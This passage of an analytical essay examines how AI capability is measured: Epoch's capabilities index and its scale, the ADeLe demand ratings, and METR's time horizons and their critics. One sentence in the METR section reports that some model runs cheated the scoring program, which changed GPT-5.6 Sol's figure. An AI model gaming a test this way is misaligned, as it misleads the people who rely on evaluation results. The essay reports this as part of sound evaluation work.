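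Epoch AI has estimated the change of pace in two ways. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a break in the trend of the best scores and found one in April 2024, after which those scores rose about 90% faster. The September analysis instead separated *reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length before answering, from other models. The best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, and the best other models by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the other models' rate.

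The first reasoning models came out five months after April 2024, so they can't have caused a break on exactly that date. The date may not be very precise, though. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper with the same title, acknowledges that its method for detecting accelerations assumed a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more gradual. The September analysis sorts the models into groups instead of looking for a date, but it therefore assumes the division it measures.

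If the trend for reasoning models continues, the best model at the start of 2027 will score about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176.

### Does the scale measure distances?

On Epoch's graph, the leading reasoning models follow a nearly straight line, which looks like steady progress. Epoch AI encourages this reading by describing the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that neither the ECI nor any other current measure of AI capability can support such claims.

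His argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of scale. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was a second or an hour ahead. On an *interval scale*, equal differences mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, as weight does, so one amount can be twice another. Claims that AI progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down need at least an interval scale, and a claim that one model is twice as capable as another needs a ratio scale.

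Suppose the best model gains 14 ECI points a year for two years. The middle row below converts its ECI into a quantity that doubles every five points, and the bottom row uses Epoch's curve to convert it into an expected ARC-AGI score.

| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 136 | 150 | 164 |
| A quantity that doubles every 5 points | 1 | 7.0 | 48.5 |
| Expected ARC-AGI score | 12% | 72% | 98% |

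Progress is steady in the top row, accelerates in the middle row and slows down in the bottom row. The models are in the same order in all three rows, so their order can't show which picture of progress is right. The middle row isn't arbitrary, because when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the *time horizon* measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task that a system completes half the time.

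Taken literally, the exponential picture has odd consequences. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 293 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this single upgrade would have been a greater advance than all the progress in AI before it.

#### From scores to ability

For a score to indicate capability, it has to reflect whatever the test measures, and that has to reflect what people care about. Rankings are fairly reliable even if these two links are loose. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. That conclusion would require both links to be almost exact, as they are when a stopwatch measures how fast someone runs 100 metres.

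Lewis compares capability to skill at football. A stopwatch measures running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better, all else being equal. But the best players in history don't run ten times faster than ordinary professionals, and there is no natural unit for how much better they are.

In the ECI, the distances come from the S-shaped curve in the formula. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves would fit the data just as well and give different distances. Lewis considers this a minor problem in practice. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a different curve would probably leave the overall shape of the graph much the same.

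His more serious objection is that the benchmarks change along with the models, because people write new ones to separate the current leaders. If real progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models of similar capability more and more sharply, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The statistical model can distinguish this from steady progress only because it assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, merely shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

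Another fix is to use only tests with the same slope. One more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every test, which gives a true interval scale. Lewis considers this the right kind of scale but says it measures the wrong thing. It measures success at test questions, and how that relates to general capability is still unknown.

#### Did progress speed up in 2024?

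This objection matters most for the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the first reasoning models, which are especially good at such tasks. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Part of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from a change in what the index measures.

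Epoch AI had looked for the acceleration in other data and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, which it reports began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation, because METR's measure of time horizons also combines easy, very short tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, as his explanation predicts.

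Lewis is right that his evidence is far from conclusive. Reasoning models and reasoning benchmarks arrived together, so both explanations predict a break at about the same time. A single benchmark without an acceleration is also weak evidence, particularly if its slope is shallow, because an acceleration would be harder to see. Giving models from before and after 2024 the same tests would help, but the tests would have to be easy enough for the old models and hard enough for the new ones.

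### What order alone can support

Some claims about capability require only a ranking of systems, not the distances between their scores. A ranking can show that capability has kept rising, as long as later models keep beating earlier ones on a broad range of tests. It can also show that a system has passed a threshold, such as the score of a particular group of people.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results for three models on a programming benchmark and a test of business workflows:

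| | FrontierSWE v2 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Fable 5.2 beats Astra on both tests, so it will be ahead in any average of the two. Gemini 4 Carbon comes last on one test and first on the other, so its rank depends on how much weight each test gets. As the number of tests grows, fewer models beat a rival on all of them, and more of the ranking depends on how the tester combines the scores.

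A ranking also becomes more informative when it includes release dates. In Epoch AI's data, the first model from a Chinese developer to score above GPT-5 was GLM-5.1, which came out eight months after GPT-5. Stretching or squeezing the score scale would not change that gap, because it is measured in months. The order of the two models is uncertain, however, since GLM-5.1's range runs from 149.3 to 152.0 and GPT-5 is fixed at 150.

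Lewis allows that people can sometimes also judge which of two gaps is larger. Most would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, that the United States is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger. People may be able to make similar judgements about AI models when the gaps differ greatly, though they disagree far more about AI than about how democratic North Korea is.

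### Anchors outside the tests

Money and time have units that don't depend on any benchmark. When Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that Fable cost $7.63 per task to run and Astra cost $3.26. Fable therefore cost 2.3 times as much for the same score, a ratio that is meaningful in a way that a ratio of index scores is not. OpenAI claimed a much larger cost difference in November, according to IBTimes UK. It said its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task.

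Price does not measure capability. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and it could have made the same cut without changing the model. Cost per task also depends on how much text a model produces and how hard its developer is competing for customers. Cost per task is most useful for comparing models that do the same work equally well.

Human working time is harder for a developer to change, and a doubling from one hour to two is easier to understand than a five-point increase in ECI. But a system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable, because the time a task takes also depends on the skill of the person doing it.

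Lewis thinks economic effects are the least bad summary, because people already know why they matter. A doubling of unemployment would obviously be important, while it is hard to say whether an ECI of 300 should worry anyone. Economic effects also depend on prices, products and how quickly people change the way they work. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to detect.

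## Rating what tasks demand in order to predict success

A combined index infers how hard a test is from how well models do on it, so adding one model's results can change another's score. The alternative is to read each question, rate what it demands, and compare the ratings with a single system's successes and failures. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) did this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. They call the rated collection ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They wanted to predict success on individual questions, which an average score can't do.

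### The scales

Eleven of ADeLe's 18 scales are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text, modelling other people's minds and knowing what one doesn't know. Five are for areas of knowledge. The last two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and *volume* is how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

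Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. Zhou and colleagues wanted a 3 on one scale to be comparable with a 3 on another, so they tied the levels to the share of people who could answer correctly. The rubric for knowledge of the natural sciences looks roughly like this:

| Level | Label | Education needed | People who could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
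| 0 | None | None | Nearly everyone |
| 1 | Very low | Elementary school | Most people |
| 2 | Low | Middle school | About 1 in 10 |
| 3 | Intermediate | High school | About 1 in 100 |
| 4 | High | Undergraduate | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+ | Very high | Graduate | About 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

Formally, a question's level is the smallest number *l* for which a random group of 10^*l* people would include at least one correct answer 95% of the time. (The paper says "highest", but that must be a slip, since a larger group is always more likely to include someone who knows the answer.)

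Nobody gave the questions to large groups of people to check these shares. Zhou and colleagues call the rule a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to future work. The rule does seem to need it. For example, they suggest that one psychological test may be level 4 for modelling other minds. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Most children pass by about the age of five, so the one-in-1,000 rule would put the test at level 0 or 1.

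### Who does the rating

Rating every question on every scale takes 289,944 judgements, so Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o make them. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 examples by hand, with three people rating each example, and discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and anything above 0.7 counts as good, GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86, and the human raters' agreement with each other before the discussion averaged 0.83.

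The human raters had helped write the rubrics, so their agreement with GPT-4o shows that it applies the rubrics much as their designers do. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are right. Some ratings also differed widely. For example, GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilization a 4 for applied science, while the human raters gave it a 0.

GPT-4o was the most predictable of the models tested, but it had also rated the tasks. It was still the most predictable when Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, which suggests that its role as rater didn't explain the result.

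### From ratings to an ability

Suppose that in a puzzle every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The solver has to say what follows about A and E, and the correct answer is that nothing does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle may be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for modelling other minds.

To predict whether a model will solve a question that demands logical reasoning, a tester first measures the model's ability in logical reasoning. The tester runs the model on all of ADeLe and plots its success rate at each level of logical demand. Most questions make several demands at once, so the point for level 3, for example, includes only questions that demand level 3 in logic and no more than level 3 in anything else. The tester then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the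 time.

This number depends less than an average does on the mix of easy and hard questions in a test. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% on the questions used for its curve. If a tester added 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

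DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, has an ability of 4.3 in logical reasoning. With a standard logistic curve, its chance on the level-4 puzzle is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4.3 - 4)}} \approx 57\%$$

if logic is the only thing that could trip it up.

### Combining several demands

Real questions make many demands, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. One option is to treat the demands as separate hurdles and multiply the chances. The table does this for the same model on three mathematics benchmarks. It uses only quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction (where the model's abilities are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2) and the approximate demand of a typical question:

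| Benchmark | Typical demands | Chance on each scale | Product | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2, 1, 0 | 92%, 96%, 99% | 88% | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 3, 3, 3 | 82%, 79%, 77% | 49% | 61.8% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 4, 4, 4 | 62%, 57%, 55% | 20% | 13.3% |

This is a rough calculation that ignores 15 scales, and three benchmarks can't validate it. But it shows how raising a few demands by one level can turn a decent score into a terrible one when the demands are close to the model's limits.

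Zhou and colleagues tried a different formula, which averages over all the scales:

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18} \sigma(a_i - d_i)^{r} + g^{r}\right]\right)^{1/r}$$

Here a is the model's ability on each scale, d is the question's demand, σ is the logistic curve, and g is the chance of guessing the answer. The value r = 0.25 best separated successes from failures.

Suppose the model's ability is 4.3 on every scale, the puzzle demands only logic, and nobody could guess the answer. The formula then gives 77%, well above the 57% for logic alone, because the 17 irrelevant scales raise the average. If the logical demand were 10, far beyond the model's ability, the formula would still give 67%. It also never gives an unguessable question more than 81%, however able the model is. The formula ranks questions tolerably well, since hard ones tend to be demanding in several ways, but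 its outputs shouldn't be read as probabilities.

The paper's main predictions come from a *random forest*, a program that averages the outputs of many decision trees. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each model on its record of successes and failures. The inputs were the 18 demand ratings and the guessing number, not the ability profile.

### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% of the questions right, and the strongest, o1, got 84%.

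The predictions were scored on discrimination and calibration error. *Discrimination* is the chance that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration error* is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. If predictions are well calibrated, the model gets about 70% of questions right when its predicted chance of success is 70%.

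To see whether the method works on unfamiliar material, they left whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, out of the training data. These are the discrimination scores, averaged over the models with more weight on the accurate ones:

| What the forest has to go on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 scales and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
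| Atypicality, volume and guessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When predictions used all the scales, the predicted chances of success closely matched the actual success rates, with a calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

The strongest alternative was a Llama model that Zhou and colleagues trained to predict success from the text of the question. On familiar tasks, it distinguished successes from failures about as well as the forest did, with a calibration error of 0.04. Its discrimination score on new tasks was 0.79, below the forest's, and it trailed by much more on new benchmarks. It also needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the forest took about four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the time to produce the ratings.

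For the bottom row of the table, GPT-4o just rated how difficult each question seemed from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, these ratings achieve about four-fifths of the full method's improvement over guessing. The 18 scales are clearly better, particularly on new tasks, but much of their predictive power comes from capturing overall difficulty. Their bigger advantage is that they suggest why a model will fail.

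Prediction was also worse for the strongest model. With DeepSeek-V3's ratings, discrimination on new benchmarks was 0.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.67 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to having too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. This raises concerns about using ADeLe on current systems, because o1 dates from December 2024 and scores almost 20 points below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's index.

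### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark tests what its designers claim. Zhou and colleagues require the questions to cover a wide range of levels on the claimed ability (a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1) and to demand little of anything else (a mean below 2).

None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. The questions in a Chinese civil-service exam that supposedly tests logical reasoning varied mostly in how much applied and social science they required. The questions in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied mostly in how hard it was to find the relevant details in the text. In several tests of reasoning about time, the questions varied mostly in how much everyday knowledge they required.

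OmniMath, a set of olympiad problems, fails the condition about range for mathematical knowledge because its problems all demand similarly large amounts of that knowledge. Such a test can't locate a weak model's level, but it would be odd to say that it doesn't test mathematics.

The profiles are most useful for settling arguments about whether language models can reason. Zhou and colleagues found that MATH500, which developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, mostly demands levels 2 and 3. The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, on which models did badly, mostly demand levels 4 and 5. A model with an ability of 3.5 would do well on the first and badly on the second, so people could cite it as proof either that AI can reason or that it can't.

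The models' own profiles differed in a similar way. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds. I am cautious about the last finding because most of the benchmarks don't require modelling other minds.

That result therefore rests on relatively few questions. The spatial reasoning scale has a worse problem, since higher ratings didn't go with more failures among questions where spatial reasoning was the main demand.

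### Where the scales run out

ADeLe has very few questions above level 5, so the ability scores of strong models depend on extrapolation. To make the fitted success curves fall at high levels, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model's success rate drops to zero at level 20, and they gave this point half the total weight in the fit. The assumption has little effect on the score of a model that already fails at level 4, but it strongly affects whether a model that still does well at level 5 gets a score of 6 or 8.

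They plan to add higher levels, but at level 10 the definition calls for a random group of ten billion people, which is more than are alive. A problem that no human has solved has no level under this rule, and AI systems have begun to solve such problems. Raters would need a different way to measure how much harder one such problem is than another.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that their levels form a ratio scale, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They explain that doubling the demand halves the logarithm of the odds of success, but their own curve contradicts this. For a model with an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1, doubling the demand from level 2 to level 4 reduces the log odds from 2.3 to 0.3, which is far more than half. The levels are useful for prediction without this claim, but Lewis's objection to saying that one system is twice as capable as another still applies.

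Other researchers are extending the scales beyond capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe ratings to study *propensities*, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A co-author of the original paper, who admits to probably being biased, writes in *recent progress on the science of evaluations* that such an extension could help test whether AI systems are safe.

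Extending the method to long tasks looks harder. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with lengthy answers or several valid ones because a language model had to grade the answers, and every question in ADeLe is text that the system answers in one go. The volume scale could in principle extend to days of work, since it follows the logarithm of the time a person needs. But a rater who sees only the instructions for a week-long project can't know which problems will come up during the work, and some of them will result from what the system did earlier.

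## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Much of the work people want from AI takes hours of connected steps. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI agents on such work. It measures each task by a single number, the time a skilled person needs to complete it, rather than by ADeLe's 18 ratings. A model's time horizon is usually the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but METR also reports it for 80% success.

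### From timings to a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group times the tasks by hiring professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and asking them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours.

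A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

To test a model, METR chooses a harness, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program, which made a difference to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

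$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because of the logarithm, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen.

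Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons on METR's original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Going from 27 minutes to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so the slope is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, which lowers the log odds to about −0.30 and the chance of success to 43%. The same calculation gives the other values in this table:

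| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at five hours. It fails at some short tasks and has a fair chance at some very long ones. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

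Models can reach a 50% success rate in very different ways, as the ten-task example showed. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what makes a task hard for a model must therefore come from something other than its length.

### How fast the horizon has grown

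The first five rows below come from the expanded set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The figure and interval for Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
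| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The growth is enormous even if one takes the most cautious end of every interval. Its exact speed is harder to pin down, and METR has published several doubling times:

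| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks | Growth per year on the expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The doubling times get shorter down the table because recent models have improved faster than earlier ones. They also differ between the two sets of tasks. METR increased the total from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the expanded set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend steeper. (The figures since 2019 agree partly because METR didn't retest the oldest models and used their original estimates in both.)

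METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty because it added them without a rigid selection rule. A horizon in hours, like an index score, depends on which tasks the tester chose, and the effect on the trend is large. Since 2024, the horizon has grown about 10-fold a year on the original tasks and 17-fold a year on the expanded set.

METR revised its estimates again on 3 March 2026 to correct a mistake in its *regularization*, a curve-fitting penalty that discourages extreme values, such as a very steep slope. According to Metavert, this lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its 50% point lies near or beyond the end of the data, and a small change in the slope can move that point a long way. Opus 4.5 has had at least three published values: 289 minutes on the original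 tasks, 320 on the expanded ones, and 293 in the later data that Lewis used. These differences are small compared with the interval of 170 to 729 minutes in the January data.

The trend also surprised people who work with it every day. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that growth at the 2019–2025 rate would have put the longest horizon at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours or more by May of that year.

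### Running out of long tasks

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the expanded set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Its estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but the lower end of its interval was five hours, below GPT-5.2's estimate. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy", and points out that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

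The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. For the rest it used estimates, which can come from experts or from the time its testers took while checking the task. If those estimates are 50% too high, METR will overstate the time horizon of a model that can do these tasks, and repeating the runs won't correct the error. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

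METR published an update on 20 November 2026, titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new set of tasks, TH2, includes more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the earlier sets. Reportedly, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year, and the best models' horizons are about a work week. The lengths of the new long tasks are again estimates, so the work-week figure is only approximate.

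The most informative additions may be the tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. That may be slightly too harsh, since METR's own phrase is "borderline-useful". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

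The models may have this weakness because developers train them by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer immediately, as in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. A set of only checkable tasks therefore favours the skills that developers can train most easily. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the models' poor results didn't surprise him, but thought researchers need to do much more work of this kind. Two tasks are too few to show how far judgement lags behind coding.

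#### Measuring in dollars

METR no longer relies on time horizons alone. The November update also uses an index called the MCI, and METR has proposed an *expenditure horizon*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this as the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

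METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people need about 16 hours of work to cut the training time by 1%, which costs about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized entry. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

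This approach gives credit for partial progress, which a pass mark can't do, and it includes the cost of failed ideas, on which people spent most of their time. But METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and the horizon depends on it directly. If people really needed $5,000 for each percent, the agents would look much more cost-effective without having improved. It is also unusually hard to gain another percent in a contest that people have already optimized for two years.

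### Tidy tasks and newcomers' times

METR's tasks are much neater than most jobs. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are so unrealistic that it is hard to say what the results show at all. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program has to be able to score the answer, which leaves little room for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

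METR accepts the point about realism and has measured some of its effects. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. A program might pass every automatic test and still need a lot of work before a colleague would accept it. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 16-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another occupation.

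Witkin concludes too much from this. A well-specified task that takes a skilled programmer a day is still hard, and the models of 2023 could do almost no tasks like it. The results are good evidence of rapid progress on such software tasks, though they are a poor basis for estimating how many employees a company could replace.

He also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. METR says that most of the people it hired attended one of the world's top 100 universities, which makes them unlike programmers in general. Timing skilled people is reasonable if the goal is to compare AI systems with skilled people, but there should be enough of them that one unusually slow person doesn't change the result much. Counting only successful attempts adds another bias, since people who would have needed the longest may give up and drop out of the average.

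Another problem is that METR's professionals are new to each task. In an ordinary job, people know the code, remember earlier conversations and know whom to ask. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in that time, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. Suppose a repair takes a newcomer eight hours, seven of them spent learning how the system works. The engineer who built the system might finish in one hour. A model that can make the repair is credited with an eight-hour task, but it saves that engineer an hour at most.

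### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects mainly to the 50% success threshold in METR's chart, a rate at which a worker would soon lose their job. He calls reliability the key problem with generative AI and argues that the threshold doesn't address it at all. He also disputes that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart, because models would still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if METR required 80% or 95% success.

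*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as about four hours, well within the range that METR's tasks cover. The choice of threshold can change which models seem to have improved. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but The Decoder noted that its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. Its advantage was mainly on longer tasks.

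Higher thresholds are much harder to measure. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program that rejects every answer, even a perfect model can't score above 99%. METR adds that it would need many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%, and it is hard to design a meaningful software task that takes seven seconds. These figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the model is on short tasks.

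METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects higher thresholds to follow the same trend. That is plausible, but similar growth rates don't make the horizons similar in length. A 50% success rate may be very useful to a developer with good automatic tests, who can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes. It may save no time for someone who has to check a long analysis line by line.

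### How agents do on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks that the company's staff needed done, without help. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's. I calculated the others by drawing the kind of curve METR uses through each pair of figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

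| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

With only two points per curve, the implied horizons are very rough, especially at 80%, which lies far outside the measured range. Still, they show how much the threshold matters. The horizon would have doubled about every five months at 50%, not far from METR's trend, but hardly changed at 80%. Someone could therefore use the same four percentages to argue that progress is fast or that it is slow.

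Success also varies greatly with the kind of work, so a single horizon for "AI research" would hide large differences. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

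#### Naam's argument

Naam uses data of this kind to argue that the familiar charts badly mislead people about the current level of AI and its growth. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests or from faulty tools. He compares these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five points correspond to a doubling of the horizon. The extrapolated horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. For OpenAI, that would mean almost nine hours instead of 16 minutes.

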